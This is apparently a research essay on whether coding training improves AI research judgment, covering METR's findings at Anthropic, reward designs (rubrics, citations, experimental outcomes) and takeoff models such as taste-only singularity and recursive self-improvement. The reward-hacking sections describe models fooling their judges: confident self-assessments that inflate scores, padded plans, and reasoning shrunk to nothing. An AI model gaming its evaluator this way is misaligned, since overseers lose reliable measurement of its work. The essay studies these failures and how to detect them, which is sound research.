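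Designing an evaluation is real research work, and METR's staff are well placed to judge it. A good design has to measure something that matters, which no quick check can confirm. The result would be more informative with a human comparison, since METR's researchers might also reject most designs by outsiders who don't know what the organisation has already tried. The task of scoring philosophical arguments does include a human comparison, but it is less like the decisions AI researchers make.

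Part of the gap is probably about judgment, given these results and the near-chance scores of some strong coding models on TASTE. We can't tell how large that part is, because nobody has expressed performance on these tests in hours that can be compared with a coding horizon.

### What the companies report about their own research

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In the same report, it said that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might correct a bad research decision or only supply a password, so the figure doesn't measure judgment directly.

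OpenAI also sorted the text its agents wrote by research activity, using Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to work on, through design and coding, to communicating results. Very little of the text was high-level planning, partly because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI adds that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

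For its November update, OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas in two recent models had come from. According to Infobae, the researchers in charge of pretraining credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra and said models had only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

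These recollections come from a small group, and people may claim more credit than they deserve. Still, the recollections suggest that agents can be extremely useful without much research taste. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But some of the company's researchers complained that agents lack taste and that their work needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

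Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The rise is still striking, but a model can lead a project after a person has chosen its question, so the 26% doesn't measure how much of the research judgment Claude supplies.

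### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded, in a report published on 5 November, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

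The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates that share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

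METR also gave reasons why the speed-up might be smaller or larger than it looks. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

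Even if METR is right about the cause, AI could have doubled the pace of research without improving anyone's research judgment. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time in a typical project, and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, a speed-up of about 2.2, while people make every decision as before. That would fit what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing on its own.

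Faster coding doesn't always speed up research as much, however. In July, METR (2026) used the growth in code at Anthropic to estimate how much faster researchers there might be working, and one version of the calculation gave a speed-up factor of 2.33 to 2.66. But METR warned that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose, and that some of the extra code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. When Anthropic released Mythos, it had estimated that the overall speed-up to its research was well short of a doubling.

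Staff surveys are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. For the same reason, METR (2026) had asked about speed and value separately in an earlier survey of AI use at work. Someone who finishes ten minor tasks she would otherwise have skipped, for example, has become much faster but not ten times as useful.

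Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team. The doubling is a serious estimate by people who saw the data, but it concerns verifiable tasks, and the published evidence doesn't show how much of it extends to research judgment.

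### Why the gap can't settle the question

A gap between coding and research doesn't prove that transfer fails, and a shrinking gap wouldn't prove that transfer works. A simple model explains why. Suppose a company's coding horizon doubles C times in a year. Let t be the number of research doublings that each coding doubling brings through transfer, and let D be the research doublings that come from everything else, such as training on research tasks or reading more papers. The research horizon then doubles

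R = tC + D

times. If outsiders see three doublings in coding and one in research, the gap has grown fourfold. Transfer could explain all of the research progress (t = 1/3, D = 0) or none of it (t = 0, D = 1). In the first case the gap would keep growing every year even though transfer works. And if t were zero but direct training brought four research doublings, the gap would halve without any transfer.

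Outsiders can estimate C and R, with difficulty, but they can't estimate t and D separately because the leading companies keep their training mixes secret. Those mixes may already include research tasks, and the resulting gains would look to outsiders like transfer from coding.

Most of the evidence so far fits both explanations.

| Observation | If coding practice improves judgment | If it doesn't |
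|---|---|---|
| Real research work lags far behind coding benchmarks | Only part of the gain carries over, or missing context hides it | Judgment needs training of its own |
| Some strong coding models score near chance on TASTE | The improvement is too small for 92 pairs to detect | This is the expected result |
| TasteVal scores have risen quickly | This is the expected result | Companies train on similar tasks, or base models have improved |
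| Codex contributed to some ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra | Better reasoning helps in discussions of research | The model knows more of the literature, or has trained on research |
| AI has sped up research at Anthropic | Models make better research decisions | Models write code faster |

The timing of progress is also weak evidence of transfer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. RLVR is central to how developers make reasoning models, but these models also write much more before they answer, and companies improved their base models and tools over the same period. Any of these changes could have improved research judgment.

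Adding more coding practice while holding the rest of training fixed could distinguish the two explanations. If coding practice improves judgment, scores should rise on tests where the model writes no code, including tests in fields with few checkable tasks. If it doesn't, those scores should stay level until the developer adds something that teaches research more directly.

The improvement in designs for political science studies may not support the first prediction. AI companies have little reason to train models on such designs with a verifier, but a better base model or better example answers could also have produced the improvement, because textbooks and papers explain natural experiments in detail.

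Anthropic already has much of the data for a stronger comparison. According to Mowshowitz's quotations, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the amount of training compute used in each domain. Plotting research judgment scores against the compute used for coding training would provide some evidence, but it would be weak because successive models differ in almost every way. It would be better to give the same judgment tests to one model before and after a stage of training only on coding.

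Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a training recipe, but it applies much less to publishing two sets of test scores. The scores would show whether the coding stage changed the model's judgment without revealing how Anthropic carried out that stage.

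## Can research judgment be trained directly?

If developers can reward research judgment itself, they don't have to rely on coding practice to improve it. Researchers have tried rewards based on written criteria, on the citations that papers later received, and on the results of past experiments. All three have improved models on their developers' own tests. But only the reward based on experimental results depends on whether an idea worked, and it is expensive to produce for new ideas.

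### Turning a checklist into a reward

With a rubric reward, a model marks a response against a list of written criteria, and the marks add up to a single number. Take the student who wants to know whether language models learn faster from texts ordered by length. A short rubric for her experiment plan might look like this, with the marks for two possible plans:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
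|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders use the same texts, model size and computing | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Each order gets several runs from different random starting points | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| The plan checks whether short and long texts differ in kind | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| The plan avoids setting the target after seeing the results | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |
| The plan estimates how much computing it needs | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |

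These weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who calculate

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Both plans score 2.9 out of 3.9, or about 0.74, even though luck could explain any result from Plan A and Plan B can't separate the effect of length from that of subject matter. Adding up marks lets a plan offset a serious flaw by doing well on everything else. RLVR is the special case of this scoring with a single criterion, such as passing the unit tests.

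Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The smaller model then wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and the scores served as rewards for training with GRPO. The best overall results came from showing GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of 10, which avoids setting fixed weights for the criteria. The table compares ways of training the model for medical conversations.

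| Training | Score on 1,000 medical conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A mark out of 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped even without a reference answer, and helped more with one. GPT-4o-mini also scored the main medical comparisons, so part of the gain there could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But rubric training improved results on multiple-choice science questions, where the score hardly depends on a judge.

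### Rubrics for research plans

An open research question has no reference answer, but a finished paper can supply something similar. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used 6,872 machine-learning papers in this way:

1. A model reads a paper and writes down the research goal its authors faced, along with criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model keeps the ten best criteria.
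2. The model in training sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
3. A frozen copy of the original model marks each plan. A criterion counts as met only if that part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.
4. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or ignores the required format.

By this formula, Plan A would get 4/5 = 0.8, or −0.2 if it were too long. The length limit matters because longer plans tend to meet more criteria and models tend to score them generously.

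Twenty-five experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They judged the trained model's plan sounder in 72.5% of comparisons and more likely to lead to good results in 73.4%, but clearer to carry out in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%.

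This is good evidence that training can make experimental designs look better to experts. But nobody carried out the plans, and Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of untested ideas poorly predicted how the ideas turned out. The loss of feasibility is especially worrying because some of the AI ideas in that study proved impractical.

The criteria may also penalise good plans that differ from the paper. For example, one published rubric requires "a trial-and-error methodology" for a goal about improving the instructions that models read before using software tools. The goal doesn't name this method, which was presumably the paper's own.

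The training carried over between fields. A copy of the model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on recent preprints from many subjects, according to three AI graders. Since the graders used the same kind of rubric as the training, the model may have learned either to plan well in general or to write plans that satisfy rubrics. Goel and colleagues think their training mostly brings out planning ability the model already had.

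### Letting a model judge without a checklist

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed grading rules with a model that gives partial credit based on how likely an answer is to agree with the reference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this verifier beat a 72-billion-parameter one by 8.6%, and the gains extended to seven benchmarks outside the training data. This helps with questions whose answers can be phrased in many ways, but not with choosing a research question, which has no reference answer.

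When a task has no reference answer, a developer can score responses with a reward model and let the model being trained reason before it answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether the reasoning helps. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 everyday requests with the same reward model. The copy that reasoned first averaged 44.0 on three conversation benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for the copy that answered directly. Three other starting models gained between 3 and 7 points from reasoning. Before training, the Llama model reasoned in simple checklists. Afterward, it listed constraints, grouped themes and revised drafts.

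*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that first trains a language model judge to reason before it scores an answer, then uses its scores as the reward. The method outperformed both RLVR and ordinary preference tuning on mathematics, physics and open-ended requests.

Models can learn to reason before answering even on tasks without a verifier, as long as a good enough judge scores their answers. Developers can train such a judge for conversation on large collections of human preferences, but they have far less preference data for research proposals, and experienced researchers often disagree about them.

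### What happens when the judge is wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias might favour long answers, flattery or claims by the model that its answer is good. GRPO can turn a small bias into a strong training signal. Suppose eight proposals are equally good, but four of them end with a confident self-assessment, which raises the judge's score from 0.50 to 0.55. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.025. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A bias a tenth as large would produce the same advantages. Random noise or real differences in quality would weaken the effect.

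Models trained against a judge can learn to fool it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did this by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a more severe failure in a model for Indian languages. On tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% after training against a judge, and the model often just copied the Indian-language source. When its developers also rewarded short reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose.

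Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with research plans. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans, and its scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The main results use the version from step 100.

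Comparing two judges in this way is now a standard test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a judge that is always too generous only shifts the whole curve upwards, so hacking is visible when the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method proposed in *Rubric Dropout* leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins.

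These tests need a better judge than the one used in training. Goel and colleagues note that a company training the strongest existing model has no stronger model to use as the judge and would need human experts. That makes the tests slow and expensive for the models that matter most to automated research.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the scientific community as the judge. Their method has three stages:

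1. They paired papers from the same field and period, and labelled the one with significantly more citations as the better. From 2.1 million papers, they obtained 720,341 pairs.
2. They trained a judge with GRPO. It reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and picks one, with a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper.
3. They trained an idea generator. It reads one paper's title and abstract and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

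The second stage is RLVR with citation counts as the ground truth. The third compares ideas with each other and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins. If four ideas win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The average reward is always 0.5, so the winner gets a positive advantage even if all four ideas are bad. With unit tests, four failed attempts would all get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

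The table shows how a 30-billion-parameter judge improved. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the correct paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science alone | 64.4% | 70.9% |
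| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge's skill extends beyond its training data, though less well to other fields. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. The trained judge, a much smaller model, scored about one point higher, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs.

### Do citations measure quality or fashion?

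Citations probably reflect both quality and fashion. The judge's better agreement with reviewers' scores suggests that it learned something about quality, since reviewers are supposed to assess the work itself, although fashion may influence them too. But the judge also got better at predicting online attention, which depends more on fashion.

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge was just favouring famous names or popular subjects. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when they compared papers linked to the same professor, or papers on closely matched topics, so neither preference fully explains the improvement. Even within a topic, however, a convenient dataset can collect more citations than a careful experiment that saves other researchers from a dead end, and a model trained on citations would learn to prefer the dataset.

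Abstracts usually report results, which a proposal doesn't have, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise studies that succeeded. The generator could then win comparisons by describing an untested method as though it were certain to work.

Three other AI models compared the trained generator's ideas with the original model's and preferred the trained generator's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead used an untrained model as the judge during training, the generator still won 73.0% of comparisons. Most of the improvement over an even 50% therefore didn't depend on citations, and may have come from learning to write ideas that AI judges generally rate highly. No human experts judged the ideas and nobody tested them in experiments, so the evidence that the judge can predict citations is much stronger than the evidence that the generator produces good ideas.

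### Learning from experiments that others have run

Published experiments provide more reliable labels for training. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They removed the results from the descriptions and labelled the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 labelled pairs and let it search older papers before predicting which method would win.

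On 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer idea, accuracy rose from about 51% to 77%. The model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests it hadn't just learned to pick the newer one. That was a risk because papers usually report that their own method won. The model slightly favoured longer and more complex ideas.

Experts found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Even choosing the best specialist on each topic after the results were known gave only 27 correct answers (60%).

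The most demanding test used 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, which random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time. Always giving the same answer might also have done well. For example, always picking the existing method would have scored 61% if it had won 20 of the 33 comparisons.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used public leaderboards to build 11,488 pairs of research ideas and trained an 8-billion-parameter model. One version was trained to give the correct label directly. Another was trained first on a few examples of reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct prediction. Both versions had to answer correctly whichever idea in a pair came first.

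| Test pairs | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained on labels | Trained with reinforcement learning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, as in training | 25.3% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, such as speech and chemistry | 12.6% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| The test pairs of Wen and colleagues | 20.1% | 63.4% | 67.5% | not tested |

Some of these gains come from learning to be consistent. A model that always applied a worthless rule, such as picking the idea whose description comes first alphabetically, would score about 50%. Results on language tasks are well above that, but results in other fields aren't. In those fields, the trained models did about as well as GPT-5, which had no training for the task. The 67.5% in the last row is more encouraging, because another team built that test differently.

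Models without such training can also do better than chance. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reward hacking still appeared in the reasoning, even though a model can't easily fake the outcome of an old experiment. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples, it stopped giving reasons and only named a winner. When they penalised short responses, it began repeating the same three or four sentences. The version that did best on the two outside tests often gave shallow reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Its predictions may be useful, but a researcher couldn't learn much from its explanations.

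Outcome training turns part of experimental judgment, choosing between two methods for a fixed goal and benchmark, into a checkable task. It doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on, and it gives a model little practice at spotting ideas too weak to appear in a published comparison.

### What does an outcome reward cost?

Learning from old experiments takes little new work because other people have already run them. Researchers in the study by Si and colleagues needed about 100 hours per idea. At that rate, 3,000 new ideas would take about 300,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work. Agents can now do much of that work, but the experiments still need computing time.

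Suppose a developer trained a model to propose experiments, using as many attempts as R1-Zero, which made 512 in each of 10,400 training steps. The table uses assumed times of two seconds on one ordinary processor core to run a set of unit tests, and five seconds on one GPU for a model to predict an experiment's result. It excludes the compute needed to generate the attempts.

| Source of the reward | One attempt | One step | Whole training run |
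|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 2 core-seconds | 0.3 core-hours | 3,000 core-hours |
| A model's prediction of the result | 5 GPU-seconds | 0.7 GPU-hours | 7,400 GPU-hours |
| A half-hour experiment | 0.5 GPU-hours | 256 GPU-hours | 2.7 million GPU-hours |
| The same experiment, run four times | 2 GPU-hours | 1,024 GPU-hours | 10.6 million GPU-hours |
| A 40-hour project, as in TasteVal | 40 GPU-hours | 20,480 GPU-hours | 213 million GPU-hours |

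At $2 per GPU-hour, the single half-hour experiments would cost about $5 million and the 40-hour projects about $430 million. If each step also has to wait for its results, 10,400 steps would take 217 days with half-hour experiments and 47 years with 40-hour projects, however many processors the developer owns. A developer could use far fewer steps, but the model would get much less practice than coding models do.

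Researchers have tried training research judgment directly on a small scale. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training a model to propose research ideas, using each idea's measured result as the reward. Each batch needed 256 GPUs for ideas about post-training and 1,024 for ideas about training a small language model from scratch. The average reward rose, but the best result did not improve. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same pattern and explains that the model's ideas became less varied as it settled on simple ones that reliably worked. Rewarding real outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment, because a model can raise its average reward by avoiding risky ideas.

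Predicting outcomes is the obvious way to save money. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a frozen model with records of earlier experiments predicts how much each proposal would help, and the reward depends on that prediction. Judging a proposal then takes one model call instead of a training run. But the proposing model may learn to find ideas that the predictor overrates, as it would with any fallible judge. The developer could check for this by running a small random sample of the proposals. In the half-hour example, testing one in a hundred would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times as much as all the predictions.

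## What does the answer change in forecasts of automated AI research?

If training on coding tasks also improves research judgment, AI research could keep getting faster after AI systems have taken over the coding. If it doesn't, automated coding may bring one large speed-up, and any further speed-up would depend on improving judgment some other way.

### A hundred-day project

Suppose a project takes ten rounds of experiments. In each round, a researcher spends five days writing code and then waits five days for the experiment to run. The numbers are only an illustration.

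| | Rounds | Coding per round | Running per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 10 | 5 days | 5 days | 100 days |
| Free coding | 10 | 0 days | 5 days | 50 days |
| Better judgment | 5 | 5 days | 5 days | 50 days |
| Both | 5 | 0 days | 5 days | 25 days |

Once coding takes no time, a better coder can't shorten the project any further, but halving the number of rounds still halves its length. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same amount of computing. A company could also shorten the remaining 50 days by buying faster hardware or running several experiments at once, though running them at once would mean designing some before seeing the results of others.

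### How the AI Futures Model represents judgment

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, describe a simulation of how an AI company might automate its own research. The simulation, called the AI Futures Model, has three stages:

1. AI systems take over coding. This stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace the company's entire coding staff. Its date comes mainly from extending METR's time horizons.
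2. AI systems catch up in research taste. This stage ends with a system that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete.
3. AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or progress fizzles out. A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks.

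Taste here includes setting research directions as well as selecting experiments and learning from them, so the simulation doesn't separate problem choice from experimental judgment. It multiplies what the company gets out of its experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research throughput depends on coding labour and on the compute available for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. When coding labour is already plentiful, faster progress has to come mostly from more compute or better research taste.

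The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) raises an AI system's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations. A survey of 12 people gives some support for the scale among humans, but nobody knows whether it holds for systems far better than any human.

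The simulation doesn't track what a system was trained on. Transfer from coding would affect both the taste a system has when it becomes an automated coder and the rate at which that taste improves afterwards. If coding practice improves judgment, the second stage could be short; otherwise, a company could have an automated coder well before it has a good automated researcher.

The cause of the improvement also affects how long the trend can last. Improvement that relies on rewards from real experiments might slow sooner than improvement from coding practice, because real experiments cost much more to run.

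### A takeoff driven by taste alone

Kokotajlo and colleagues use the term "taste-only singularity" for a takeoff in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last solely because research taste improves, while coding ability and the company's computing power stay the same.

Whether this happens depends on two opposing forces. New improvements become harder to find as software gets better, but better software also means better taste. If S is the efficiency of the software, its growth rate is proportional to

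taste × S^(−β)

where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If taste grows in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β), and progress accelerates when m is greater than β.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one require 1.5 times as much research effort. If taste improves 1.8-fold with each doubling, the next two doublings take 10 and 8.3 months. If taste improves only 1.2-fold, they take 15 and 18.8 months.

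*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* points out that gains in taste add to gains in speed, coding and the number of AI copies working in parallel, so together they could be enough for a takeoff even if gains in taste alone aren't.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into the simulation

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of their parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. TasteVal offers a measurement of one guessed parameter, the rate at which taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 4.6 points since. Faster growth in general capability explains little of the change in TasteVal's trend over time, since the multiplier's doubling times imply that ECI scores rose by about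 1.1 points a month before GPT-5.2 and 1.5 after it.

Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling about every 8 points. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations in which Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his figure with theirs.

| | Kokotajlo's rate | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
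| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves forward by about 19 months, from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and they depend on several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in leading companies' research as it does on TasteVal, although the companies' experiments are much larger and run in parallel.
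- The rate since December 2025 continues.
- Problem choice and other parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't test improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters, as he set them on 16 August 2026, are right.

The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points that includes Kokotajlo's original guess. The older rate of 15.7 points would have lowered his probability, so his higher probability depends entirely on the trend since December 2025. Part of that trend may come from how scores flatten late in a TasteVal run, and they may flatten differently in frontier research.

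The forecast also depends on whose parameters are used. Lifland's gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity in the December 2025 version. Lifland, Kokotajlo and a third co-author on the simulation also supported the design of TasteVal, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

### Easy improvements may run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that agents bring one-off jumps in progress more than a lasting acceleration. They compare research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

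λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where x is the amount spent on people (H) or agents (A), and r is how quickly that spending finds apples.

Suppose a training recipe has 100 possible improvements, and agents can find 60 of them. Each month, agents find half of the remaining improvements within their reach, while people find a tenth of all that remain. The table shows how many each group would have found working alone.

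| Months | Found by agents | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 53 | 27 |
| 6 | 59 | 47 |
| 9 | 60 | 61 |
| 24 | 60 | 92 |

After six months, a second team of agents would add almost nothing. A new model that could reach 70 improvements would add ten more and then stall too. If new models were released often, total progress could still look smooth.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model quickly, provides some evidence for this. People invented Muon, a training method that cut the training time by 21% and that developers later used in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two early contributions from AI systems each saved about 1%, one of them by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. These examples predate the strongest current models, which adapt published methods more often. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods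 in the TasteVal submissions from any model or from the experts.

Agents could still set off a self-sustaining takeoff if enough improvements are only slightly too hard for them to find now. Each doubling of their time horizon would have to lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. The AI Futures Model can't easily represent this condition because it tracks software progress as a single number, regardless of whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard. Better experimental judgment might only help agents find the easy improvements sooner, whereas a lasting acceleration would also require it to help them find improvements they otherwise couldn't.

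### How strong is the feedback loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution to AI research isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. A company's progress can therefore speed up a great deal without the acceleration being self-sustaining.

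Their estimate of the threshold works like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. It measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency just to keep progress steady.
2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
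3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort. That requires about 15% more effort per point, or 0.154 on a logarithmic scale.

To estimate the actual speed-up per point, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold.

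The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' speed is only one part of research output. But 9% is an average over the period, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reached a more favourable result in 2025, finding that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would let the feedback loop overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty class that analysis among models in which AI already matches human researchers, whereas the 9% measures how much current systems help people. Both results could be right, and AI would need research judgment, among other things, to go from helping researchers to matching them.

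Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it to their calculation. A doubling every 4.6 points is worth 0.151 per point on the logarithmic scale, but only for the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. The total gain per point is

0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on running AI researchers)

where γ measures how much a more capable model adds to each AI researcher's work. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.2 and a fully automated company splits its spending equally between the two, the gain is 0.176, which is above the threshold of 0.154. If people, experiments and AI researchers each get a third of the spending, the gain falls to 0.117. Even with γ at 0.3, it would be only 0.150.

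### If problem choice improves slowly

A company might keep spending heavily on people because AI still chooses problems badly. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that their forecasts are upper bounds if problem choice improves more slowly than experimental judgment.

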